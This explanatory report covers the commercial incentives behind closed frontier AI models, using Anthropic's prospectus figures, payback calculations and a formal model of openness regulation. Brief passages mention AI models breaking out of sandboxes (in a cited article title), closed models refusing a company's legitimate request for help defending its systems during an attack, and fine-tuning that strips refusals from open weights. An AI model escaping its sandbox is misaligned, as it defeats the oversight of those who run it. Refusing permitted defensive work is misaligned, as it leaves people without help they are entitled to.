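# Commercial incentives, closed frontier AI models and the rules that could govern them

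## What it means to keep a frontier model closed

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. The developer may sell access to everyone, offer it to a few customers or use the model only in-house. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed, while several Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, let anyone download some of their powerful models. On 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open software, but Artificial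 Analysis produced the ranking.

### From training run to paid request

A language model is a very large network of simulated connections, each with a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. In training, computers run enormous amounts of text through the network, compare its output with the real text and repeatedly adjust the weights slightly until the output follows the patterns in the data. The data are no longer needed after training, as the software consultancy Scott Logic explains in *The Rise of Open Weights*. Running the model takes only the weights, which are stored in a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and a description of the network's layout. Anyone who has both can avoid the expense of training the model, and can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own material.

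Compute means the chips, servers and electricity used to train and run models. Training uses it in one long stretch before any customer has paid, and a single run in 2025 cost about $490 million by one outside estimate. Running a trained model (inference) costs many orders of magnitude less, according to Scott Logic, but that cost recurs with every request, and someone has to own or rent machines big enough to hold the weights.

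With hosted access, a closed model runs in a data centre on machines the developer manages, and customers receive only its answers. They send requests, usually for a fee, through the developer's app or its programming interface (API), which lets other programs use the model. Developers often bill by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). At those rates, a customer who submits a 10,000-token contract (about twenty pages) and gets back a 2,000-token analysis pays 16 cents.

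### Four degrees of closure

Several arrangements lie between a model that anyone can download and one that nobody outside the company has seen. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed "a false dichotomy". Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, had already laid out six levels: fully closed, staged access, access through a hosted app, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar scale and also distinguishes customers who may only query a model from those who may fine-tune it through the developer's interface.

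Both ladders sort models largely by technical channel. Commercially, who may become a customer matters more than whether customers use an app or an API. Four degrees of access are enough to capture that difference: published weights, hosted access for all, limited access and internal-only use.

Open-weight models are at the open end of the scale. Anyone may download their weights, or parameters, whether or not their data and code are public. One example, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was released in July 2026 and has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. The analyst firm RedMonk, in *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, judges it impractical to run locally, so most users will need rented servers. In addition to its weights, an open-source model comes with its training code and a description of its data detailed enough to rebuild the model. Mozilla checked sixteen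 notable open releases in August 2026, and none included such a description.

Moonshot keeps a few powers over K3. It chose the date of publication and wrote the licence, which is stricter than the one for its predecessor, K2. It is uncertain how far such a licence binds anyone, because it is not legally settled whether copyright covers weights. The company can charge for running K3 on its own servers, and for support or customisation, but it competes with anyone else the licence allows to do the same. It cannot recall the weights or stop users from changing how the model behaves. After DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, the American search company Perplexity fine-tuned R1 to reduce the Chinese censorship trained into it. Perplexity could not have done this with a closed model. Someone else could remove a model's refusal to help with a cyberattack in the same way. Weights can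 also become public unintentionally. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to academics in February 2023, and they leaked within about a week.

A company that keeps its model closed usually sells hosted access to everyone. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and sells it to the public directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers never hold the weights, so Anthropic can attach conditions to each request. Its filters block most biology research tasks and high-risk security work such as writing exploits, and an older Claude model answers instead. Anthropic can also retune the filters, and in early testing Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than the previous version. The company watches for patterns of misuse across many requests and keeps records for 30 days unless the customer qualifies for an exemption. It charges for every token,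 and it could raise the price or cut a customer off.

Others can still capture some of a closed model's value through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Anthropic says that others do this to Claude on an industrial scale. The company has reported that the techniques used in Fable 5.2 reduce the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. The figure comes from the seller, but the problem is general, because every customer who can buy a model's answers can also collect them.

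Limited access is hosted access for selected customers or partners only. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model available to vetted security teams and life scientists, and states that it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. The safeguards are looser for the vetted users. Anthropic introduced this pairing in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and at first offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government.

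Under restricted access, the developer keeps all the control it has under general hosted access and also chooses who can buy. Anthropic charges the same standard price per token for Mythos 5.2 as for Fable 5.2, so any revenue it loses through the restriction comes from having fewer buyers. It can recover some of those sales through Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.2 to scan customers' code for flaws. Enterprise customers outside the security vetting programme can use the product, but they cannot direct the model freely. Governments can restrict access further. US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time in 2026, and Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations after the government approved. Such controls could not have retrieved the model's weights if they had been published.

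The most closed arrangement is internal-only use, in which only the company that built a model uses it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that it had no plans to release, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff used it heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself. The developer has full control of an internal model but no customers to charge, so any return comes indirectly, through faster engineering or better training material for the models it sells. Anthropic said Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release, so a company may keep a model internal without having withheld a planned product.

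A model can also be unreleased without being in use, since internal-only use starts when employees put it to work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes between research, where models run in sealed-off test environments; internal deployment, where employees use them for practical work; and external deployment, where outside people and organisations get access.

### Two claims about money and rules

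Much of the dispute over closed models is about two claims. One is that the cost of compute gives developers a commercial reason to keep their models closed. RedMonk quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, as saying, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." A developer pays for training before the new model has any customers. If it then publishes the weights, competitors can offer the same model without having paid to train it, which pushes the price down towards the cost of running the model. A developer that keeps the weights can charge more than that and use the difference to help pay for training.

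RedMonk interprets the field's history similarly. Researchers shared weights freely from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, to OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for nine months in 2019, citing the risk of misuse, and never released the weights of GPT-3, which it sold through an API from 2020. RedMonk thinks vendors closed more of their models as they saw how much they could earn by restricting access, though it allows that safety concerns played some part. RedMonk has a commercial interest in the subject, and discloses that Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft are its customers.

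The other claim is that well-designed regulation of development and release need not hinder innovation or business growth. Rules on development cover what a company does before anyone outside receives the model, such as training, securing and using it in-house. Rules on release cover the terms on which others get it. One possible rule is pre-release testing, in which a government or outside body examines a model before customers receive it. Any rule has a compliance cost, which is what a developer spends, or loses through delay, to obey it. Delay can be expensive because a model has a limited sales window, the months after release when its developer can charge a premium before rivals match it. Mozilla's estimate that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months gives some idea of how long that window lasts.

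People who make this second claim can accept that rules impose burdens, as long as they believe that some rules worth having would leave research and sales growing about as fast as before. If a rule counts as "well-designed" only when it turns out to do no damage, the claim is true by definition, so its supporters need to say in advance which rule they mean. Innovation and business growth also need to be measured separately, since a testing requirement might delay a company's sales without affecting its research.

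### Why the degree comes before the incentive

Whether commercial incentives conflict with keeping a model closed depends on the degree of closure. If the claim about compute is right, a company that needs to repay its training bill has as much reason to sell to as many customers as possible while the sales window lasts as it has to keep the weights private. Offering hosted access to everyone does both. Limited access keeps the weights private but excludes some buyers, and internal-only use excludes all of them. People who think commercial incentives favour closed models and people who think they push companies to release too much may therefore both be right, because they are talking about different degrees of closure. Anthropic has acknowledged the tension. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that the company told Axios it may slow or hold back releases even at a commercial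 cost.

Keeping a model in-house could become more profitable than selling it if the model greatly sped up the developer's own research. A developer can also offer different levels of access to the same model. Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model to the public as Fable 5.2 and to vetted users as Mythos 5.2.

A company has a safety reason not to publish a model's weights, because users can remove the safeguards from them. That reason does not settle whether the public should be able to buy hosted access with the safeguards on, or whether a company should use in-house a model it considers too risky to sell. In a statement reported by Business Today, Anthropic says that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

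### Who has a stake

Developers of closed models earn money on each request, and they would gain from rules that burden open-weight rivals. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning US policymakers about powerful open-weight models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), while researchers and startups argued for broad access. This commercial interest does not make the warnings false, and it does not always predict what a company will do. When Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, published an open letter that summer against restricting open models, OpenAI and Google signed it a day later. Developers of open-weight models have the opposite interest, because they would lose customers if their products were banned.

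Investors want a profit. Anthropic raised a record $81 billion in its stock market debut in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Before the sale, RedMonk reckoned that Anthropic and OpenAI could justify valuations near $1 trillion only if they kept growing at profitable prices and fended off cheaper models.

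Chip companies have different incentives. Nvidia's chips are a complement to models, meaning that they sell better when models are cheap, so free models are good for its business and Huang's letter served its interests. Cloud companies can rent out servers for open-weight models and also resell closed ones. Google develops closed models, publishes smaller open ones and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud business.

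Customers care about price and control. Business Standard reports that Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, has attacked per-token pricing for pushing businesses towards expensive use of AI. A business that runs an open-weight model itself pays for machines instead of tokens and keeps its confidential data in-house, but it must also handle maintenance and security. A closed model's safeguards can also block help that a customer needs. During an attack on its systems in July 2026, the model-sharing company Hugging Face tried closed frontier models, which refused its requests, and then used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model.

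A government's stated view on open or closed models may owe as much to industrial competition as to safety, because governments write the rules and also want their own industries to win. In late July 2026 the White House floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models, which Washington debated and decided against. China subsidises several of the companies that publish weights, partly through an $8 billion national fund.

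The public can gain or lose from a release without buying anything. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster works under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. A cyberattack carried out with a stripped-down model would harm people who had no part in the decision to publish the model. The public has just as little say in decisions inside closed companies, and Business Today reports that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic fear executives could put commercial interests ahead of safety.

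## Working out what a frontier model has to earn back

The prospectus that Anthropic published on 26 October 2026 has enough figures to estimate roughly how long a closed model has to sell before it repays its cost. US law requires this document, also called an S-1, from a company about to sell shares to the public.

### The formula

Over its life, after all the costs of making and selling it, a model earns its developer:

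surplus = W × Q × (p − s − f) + L − F − U

- W is the sales window, in weeks.
- Q is the amount sold per week, in millions of tokens.
- p is the average price per million tokens.
- s is the serving cost, meaning the compute that goes into producing a million tokens for paying customers.
- f is the selling cost per million tokens: marketing, plus fees to the cloud companies that resell the model.
- L is what the model earns after the window closes, less the same costs.
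- F is the fixed cost of research and training, including staff and failed experiments. It is the same whether the model finds one customer or a million.
- U is rent on compute that the developer has committed to but does not use.

The model breaks even when the surplus is zero, so the shortest window that repays it is:

W = (F + U − L) ÷ (Q × (p − s − f))

Compute contracts are easy to count twice. A developer rents machines years ahead, then uses them for training, for customers and for its own staff. Rent on the machines it uses is already counted in F, s or f, so only rent on idle machines belongs in U.

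### Anthropic's first half of 2026

Anthropic does not publish accounts for each model, so the formula can only be applied to the company as a whole. Revenue for January to June was $16.29 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, which left 85% of revenue. After partner fees and marketing, 66% remained. That gives Q × (p − s − f) a value of about $10.8 billion over 26 weeks, or a little over $410 million a week.

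The fixed cost has to be estimated. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), a newsletter post for finance chiefs, calculated that moving half of Anthropic's research and development into the cost of sales would cut its gross margin to about 55.5%. That implies research and development spending of roughly $9.7 billion for the half-year. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of compute went to training, research and internal use.

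If no reserved machines stood idle and models earn nothing once their window closes, U and L are both zero, and W is $9.7 billion divided by $410 million a week, or between 23 and 24 weeks. Anthropic would have covered six months of research with about two weeks to spare. Other overheads, about $1.7 billion by subtraction, turned that small surplus into an operating loss of $693 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026).

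Twenty-four weeks is longer than the 4.4 months, or about 19 weeks, by which Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones. Sales do not stop entirely at 19 weeks, but if they did, nearly $2 billion of the half-year's research would go unrecovered. Much therefore depends on L, which Anthropic does not disclose.

The calculation also compares sales of current models with the cost of developing the next ones. Much of the research in early 2026 went into models that were not yet on sale, while the models on sale then had been partly funded from the smaller budgets of 2025. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. Subtracting the first half's spending leaves about $5 billion for July to December. Even if all of that had gone into research, sales at the 2026 rate would have repaid it in about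 12 weeks, staff costs aside. Fast growth therefore makes the payback time look shorter, because sales are measured after the company has grown beyond the size it was when it paid for the research. If revenue levelled off while research budgets kept rising, the same formula would give a much longer payback time.

The definition of "the cost of training" matters just as much. The outside estimate of about $490 million for one 2025 run is a twentieth of Anthropic's half-year research bill, and at $410 million a week the company would earn it back in eight or nine days. Both figures are legitimate, but they measure different things. The cost of a run is what a developer would save by cancelling it. The research bill also covers the experiments that made the run possible and the ones that failed, and revenue from successful models has to cover those too. Anthropic runs its compute as a single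 pool and does not disclose how it divides the pool between training, research and serving, so outsiders cannot work out the cost of one of its runs from these accounts.

If Anthropic's first-half averages apply, it keeps 10 or 11 cents of the 16 cents a customer pays to have a twenty-page contract analysed, after spending about 2 cents on serving the request and 3 on partners and marketing. It would need roughly 4.6 billion such requests to recover the cost of a $490 million training run, and more than 90 billion to recover its research spending for the half-year.

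### Compute that Anthropic has already promised to pay for

Anthropic usually reserves compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Reserving too little raises the serving cost, s, and reserving too much raises U, so both mistakes are expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, demand exceeded Anthropic's reserved capacity, and it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that this was the main reason an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third.

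Most of the contracts leave the second risk with Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes a draft prospectus seen by Reuters, in which the company wrote, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Anthropic's agreement with Amazon has similar terms. A deal with SpaceXAI for up to $120.5 billion of capacity is looser, because either side can end it on 90 days' notice once initial periods expire in early 2027. The stricter contracts add to the pressure to sell widely, since Anthropic must pay for the capacity whether or not it is used, and serving another customer on an idle machine costs almost nothing extra.

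Press totals for these commitments range from $417 billion to about $900 billion. The lowest comes from a story by the news agency AFP, carried by TechCentral.ie. The highest comes from amended versions of the prospectus, which The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) describe. The totals differ mainly because they have different dates and because deals that Anthropic could cancel or has not fixed were counted differently.

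| Total | Where it appears | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | AFP, in TechCentral.ie | The minimum owed for chips and servers under deals signed since late 2025; leaves out cancellable and planned contracts |
| About $450 billion | Wall Street Journal, in thezvi | Cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of them non-cancellable |
| $518 billion | Reuters, in CNA | Expected spending with six partners in an earlier, confidential draft; about 80% of it fixed |
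| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | Every deal named in the October filing, including cancellable ones and estimates of future orders |
| $895.4 billion | The Standard | Anthropic's own total in the amendment of 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | Mint | The same total in a later version |

Even the largest totals are incomplete. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes that the $895.4 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under deals with no fixed dollar amount. Anthropic expects to incur $447.5 billion of the $895.4 billion by the end of 2030. That figure is close to the Journal's, but the two measure different things.

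The best single estimate of the commitments Anthropic cannot escape is probably $516 billion. In the newsletter post *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* (econjared, 2026), the economist Jared Bernstein counted $795 billion of commitments in the October filing and classed $516 billion of them as broadly non-cancellable. Tom's Hardware's figures add up to a similar amount, with $265.6 billion of minimum purchases at the end of June and about $245 billion of new minimums since then, some of them leases.

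None of these totals is due now, and how large they look next to annual sales depends on which period's sales are used. AFP calculated that $417 billion was nearly 13 years of sales at the first-half pace, but it is about six years at the third-quarter pace. A fairer comparison is between one year's payments and one year's revenue. Anthropic has committed to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after 30 September, and its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. The coming year's payments therefore roughly equal all of its revenue at that pace, so it has to keep growing or draw on savings.

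Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. On 19 November it listed on Nasdaq, selling 980 million shares at $83 each for $81.3 billion, and it raised a further $26 billion privately, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Google, Microsoft, Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD, which supply the chips or computing power that the money will help to buy, all took part in the private sale. The shares closed the first day at about $97, which valued the company at $1.8 trillion, counting every outstanding option and convertible security as a share.

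That price assumes enormous growth. Bernstein, who thinks AI valuations are a bubble, worked backwards from the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion that investors were discussing in October. Assuming a 10% annual return and a 30% operating margin, he concluded that Anthropic would need revenue of $519 billion a year by 2031. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), a more favourable reading of the same filing, also concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the compute spending. New shareholders will want that growth, although they cannot outvote the seven founders, who jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

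### What a four-week delay puts at risk

Anthropic disclosed that model versions released in the six months to 30 September brought in over 80% of its revenue for July to September. The October filing left that quarter's revenue blank, and the November amendment gave it as $16.96 billion. Eighty per cent of that is $13.6 billion, or about $4.1 billion in an average four weeks (28 of the quarter's 92 days). Applying the 80% to the first-half revenue in the October filing would wrongly give about $2 billion for four weeks.

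The $4.1 billion is an upper bound on the sales lost to a four-week delay at that quarter's pace, and the real loss would almost certainly be much smaller. The 80% covers every model version released in six months, whereas a delay usually holds up only one. Most customers would also keep using the previous model until the new one came out. The low share of revenue from older models is weak evidence against this, because it reflects what customers choose when the new model is available.

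Full machines reduce the loss further. In its filing Anthropic described itself as consistently short of compute, with more demand than it could serve. If the older model would fill the same machines, the delay costs only the difference in what the two models earn on them. Suppose the new model earns 25% more per machine. Withholding it for four weeks would then forgo about $0.8 billion instead of $4.1 billion. (The 25% is purely illustrative, since Anthropic publishes no such figure.)

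The developer can also use spare capacity for its own work. Rai (2026), in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports Anthropic's disclosure that its staff's use of Claude had exceeded the monthly wage bill since April 2026. The comparison values that use at the prices customers pay, but Anthropic does not receive this amount as income.

The loss could also be larger than this estimate. The disclosed share is "over" 80%, so the strict ceiling is all revenue for four weeks, or $5.2 billion. That ceiling excludes later sales lost when customers switch to a rival during the delay and stay there. A delay that let a competitor win several large accounts could cost more over the following year than in the month itself.

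A loss near the top of the range would threaten Anthropic's profits much more than its survival. The company's adjusted operating income for the whole third quarter was $2.5 billion, excluding some costs such as a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. A $4.1 billion drop in revenue could have wiped out that income, because partner fees would have fallen with sales but rent on reserved machines would not. The same drop would have equaled about 3% of Anthropic's cash.

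OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so only a very rough version of this calculation is possible for it. In October 2026 a source told Reuters that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was $50 billion and expected it to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI was seeking money from those investors and declined to comment. At $50 billion a year, four weeks of its total sales come to about $3.8 billion. OpenAI has not made public how much of that depends on its newest models.

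### Dean Ball's argument about the window

In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models. That month, the policy writer Dean W. Ball published 35 thoughts on the government's handling of frontier AI, two of which Willison (2026) reproduced. Ball had just joined OpenAI, which earns more when it can release models quickly and to everyone.

Ball argues that a frontier model costs an enormous amount to train, and that its developer recoups a significant fraction of that in the few months when the model is broadly available. After that, competitors catch up and margins shrink. Ball says that "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window." Market size also matters. The companies building AI data centres assume that they can sell American AI services to practically the whole world, and nobody would build a $100 billion data centre to serve only a hundred government-approved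 companies.

The figures support much of the argument about time. On the first-half numbers, Anthropic needed 23 or 24 of its 26 weeks of sales to cover its research, so losing four full weeks of sales would have left it short. Prices also fall quickly. AFP reports an estimate by the research company Morningstar that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late October 2026, partly under pressure from open-weight rivals.

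But the 80% figure, which looks like the best evidence for a short window, partly reflects how Anthropic manages its models. A developer that replaces its models every few months and moves its customers to the new ones will earn most of its money from recent models, even if the old ones could have kept selling at a good price. Falling prices also don't always squeeze margins. The share of revenue that Anthropic kept after serving costs rose from 12% to 85% in a year, as serving became cheaper and demand soared. OnlyCFO cautions that this margin leaves out the cost of the research needed to keep replacing models. The stronger form of Ball's case is therefore that the margin on each answer is healthy but lasts only as long as the developer keeps paying for new models.

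Ball's argument also depends on the window closing on a fixed date. That holds when a delay applies to one developer while its rivals carry on, because the developer can't recover the lost weeks. But if a rule delays every developer equally, most of the window moves later. Ball's sentence therefore fits a delay imposed on a single company much better than it fits a uniform testing period.

Ball's argument is stronger on the size of the market. To cover the $69.8 billion of compute due within a year, a hundred customers would have to pay Anthropic about $700 million each, before any wages or profit. A few already pay more. The five largest customers brought in 21% of third-quarter revenue, an annualised average of nearly $3 billion each. Spending drops steeply below them, and in October only about 250 organisations were spending at least $10 million a year. If access stayed limited to about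 a hundred customers, the revenue could not support the contracts Anthropic has signed.

A few weeks of limited access before general release would not necessarily do the same harm, because the buyers are still there when the restriction ends. The contracts show what investors were counting on when they signed, which is a measure of what a restriction would cost them. Whether the restriction is worth that cost depends on the risk it guards against, which payback calculations don't include.

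### Sunk costs and paper losses

The money spent training a closed model is gone by the time the model goes on sale, and the developer can recover it only by attracting customers. So although people often explain the model's price by its training cost, the price that earns most depends on what customers will pay, what rivals charge and how much it costs to serve one more request or, when machines are full, what another customer would have paid for the same capacity. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models to a fifth of its previous level, and in September Anthropic cut the price of its Opus model by 20%, though neither company's past training costs had changed.

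Training cost affects the earlier decision about whether to start a run. A developer will go ahead only if it expects sales to repay the spending. Matt Garman has remarked that he would not give away something he had spent billions to build. The reasons to keep the weights private are that they can still earn money and that a company which expected to give them away would have had less reason to train the model. The billions already spent are not themselves a reason. Similarly, the prospect of delays can make the next model less attractive to fund, although a delay cannot make a finished model more expensive.

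Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, five times its revenue, but about $72.4 billion of it came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, not from the cost of building frontier models. These notes are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of the shares the investors could claim, and accounting rules required the company to record the increase as a loss. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, explain that the notes count as a liability, so the company's success made its debts look larger.

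No cash left the company when this happened. The cost falls on existing shareholders, whose stake shrinks when the notes convert into shares. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months, and $3.4 billion remained after spending on equipment. By the end of June, it had raised $141.1 billion from investors since its founding and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had therefore used up about $9.4 billion, less than an eighth of its reported loss for that half-year.

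## Deciding whether to publish the weights

A company has already paid to train a finished model, so the decision to publish its weights depends on how much the company can earn by releasing them compared with keeping them private. That depends heavily on what else the company sells.

### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes its weights loses most of its control over price, because other companies can host the model without having to recover the cost of training it. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson counts dozens of companies that host open-weight models, generally for less than a tenth of what frontier developers charge per token. According to Wing's *Kimi* (2026), a venture capital firm's note to investors, sellers of closed models keep more than 80% of their API revenue after serving costs, while hosts of open models keep 40% to 45%. This means the seller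 of a closed model charges at least $5 for every dollar it spends on serving, and the host of an open one charges about $1.75.

Anthropic's accounts show roughly what that difference would do to a company that makes its money by selling access. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026. At an open host's margin, the same volume would have brought in about $4 billion instead of $16.3 billion. Recovering the half-year's research spending would have taken two and a half to three years, even with no marketing bill, instead of 23 or 24 weeks. Lower prices would have attracted more customers, but many of them would have bought from other hosts.

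The discount is smaller for a strong model. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, Willison (2026) found seven companies already offering it. Most charged $3 per million input tokens, the same as Moonshot. Anthropic charges $8 for Fable 5.2.

Competitors can also build on published weights. Sing Tao Headline's *Meta新AI模型传「闭源」 朱克伯格亲自指挥 训练工具包括通义千问* (2025), citing a Bloomberg report, describes Meta staff using the open-weight models Gemma (Google), gpt-oss (OpenAI) and Qwen (Alibaba) to train a model that Meta was considering keeping closed.

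Publication is also irreversible, as Jamison and Yu note in *Competing for the Future of AI* (2026). A company that keeps its weights private this year can still publish them next year, so it has a reason to wait when the benefits are uncertain.

### What it gets in return

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and few people used it. The company published the weights of later versions and gradually won users, many of them programmers. By the time K3 came out, it was on the front page of the New York Times, according to the newsletter Interconnected. For an unknown company, publishing weights can be a cheap way to advertise to customers and investors. It may also help recruit researchers who want others to see and use their work, though nobody has a good way to estimate what that is worth.

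Publishing the weights also lets a developer reach customers it lacks the hardware to serve. US export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, and Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports the argument that open weights let other companies run a Chinese developer's model on their own hardware.

Outsiders also improve published models. Researchers built Alpaca and Vicuna, two early chatbots, on Meta's Llama within weeks of its release. The original developer can learn from such work when it trains its next model. Jamison and Yu estimate that having a hundred more developers build on a model is associated with an increase of about 0.05 in its successor's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate is based on only 62 pairs of successive models and is statistically weak.

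A company that publishes its weights may earn its biggest return by selling a complement, such as chips or cloud hosting. The extra profit on the complement has to exceed the profit lost on access. At the 40% margin Wing gives for hosts, a cloud company that gave up $1 billion of profit on access would need $2.5 billion of extra hosting revenue to break even. It would have to win that business from other cloud companies, which can host the same weights. A company that dominates the market for its complement keeps much more of the benefit.

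### A game between a developer and a specialist

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, turn several of these gains and losses into a game with two players. A "generalist" owns a general-purpose model. A "domain specialist" adapts it to one field, as a company might fine-tune a chatbot on medical records. The generalist is simply the developer in what follows. The game uses these quantities:

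- ω is openness, from 0 to 1. At 0 the developer releases nothing, just above 0 it offers a closed model, and at 1 it publishes every component with no restrictions on use.
- α₀ and α₁ are the model's performance before and after the specialist's work. Revenue equals α₁, so performance and money are on the same scale.
- δ is the developer's share of revenue from the closed part of the model.
- ε is the indirect benefit of openness, such as reputation, per unit of final performance.
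- c is the cost of running the model, per unit of final performance.
- θ is the regulator's threshold. A model counts as open if ω is at least θ.
- p is the penalty for falling short of the threshold (in the payback formula the same letter stood for a price). It could be a fine, or the cost of paperwork from which the law excuses open models, as the EU's AI Act does for some of them.

The two payoffs are:

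developer = (εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − c(1 − ω)α₁ − p

specialist = (1 − δ(1 − ω))α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)² ÷ ω − cωα₁

The developer pays p only if ω is below θ. The term α₀ω represents the work of preparing a model for release, including documentation and safety measures, and rises with both openness and performance. As the model becomes more open, running costs shift from the developer to the specialist, because users of an open model host it themselves. The specialist's cost of improving the model rises with the square of the improvement and is divided by ω, so improvements are cheap on an open model and prohibitively expensive on a nearly closed one.

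Before play starts, the developer has already trained the model to α₀, and the regulator has announced θ and p. The moves then come in this order:

1. The two players bargain over δ.
2. The developer chooses ω, or withdraws the model.
3. The specialist decides whether to adopt the model and how far to improve it.

To solve the game, one works backwards from the last move. The specialist goes on improving the model until a further unit of performance would cost as much as it earns, which gives

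α₁ − α₀ = ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω) ÷ 2

The right-hand side does not contain α₀, so for a given openness and revenue share, the specialist adds the same amount to a weak model as to a strong one. At full openness that amount is about half a unit, which makes a model that starts at 0.1 about six times as valuable but one that starts at 1 only about 50% more valuable. The developer's lost sales and release costs grow with α₀, so stronger models tend to stay closed.

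### One weak model and one strong one

Both cases below set ε at 0.1 and assume Nash bargaining, in which the players pick the δ that maximises the product of their payoffs. The weak model starts at 0.1 with running costs of 0.05, and the strong one at 1 with running costs of 0.01. The first three rows are Qiu and colleagues' results, and the last two apply their equations to other rules.

| Model and rule | Openness | Final performance | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
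|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, no rule | near 0 | 0.102 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Weak, threshold 0.6, penalty 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.275 | 0.058 | 0.109 |
| Strong, no rule | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.492 | 0.491 |
| Strong, threshold 0.6, penalty 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.467 | 0.466 |
| Strong, threshold 0.5, penalty 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.112 | 0.526 |

With no rule, the developer of the weak model keeps it closed and the players split the revenue roughly evenly. Under the rule, they agree on a δ of 0.97 and the developer opens the model to 0.6. The specialist's improvement is 0.6 × (1 − 0.388 − 0.03) ÷ 2, or about 0.175, which takes performance to 0.275. The developer receives 0.123, spends 0.060 on release and 0.005 on running the model, and keeps 0.058. If it had kept the model closed at the same δ, it would have been left with 0.090 before the penalty and 0.040 after it.

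Both players end up better off, but they still need a regulator because the developer chooses openness after the bargain. Without a penalty, a developer with 97% of closed revenue would earn more by keeping the model closed, and the specialist would be left with about 0.004. The specialist would never agree to that share. The penalty makes the developer's promise to open the model believable.

The same rule doesn't help with the strong model. To reach a threshold of 0.6, the developer would have to spend 0.60 on release and could earn at most 0.54, so it pays the penalty instead and recovers half of it from the specialist through the bargain. The developer and the specialist each lose about 0.025 and the model stays closed, which Qiu and colleagues call a deadweight loss. At that threshold, a penalty above about 0.97 would make the developer withdraw the model.

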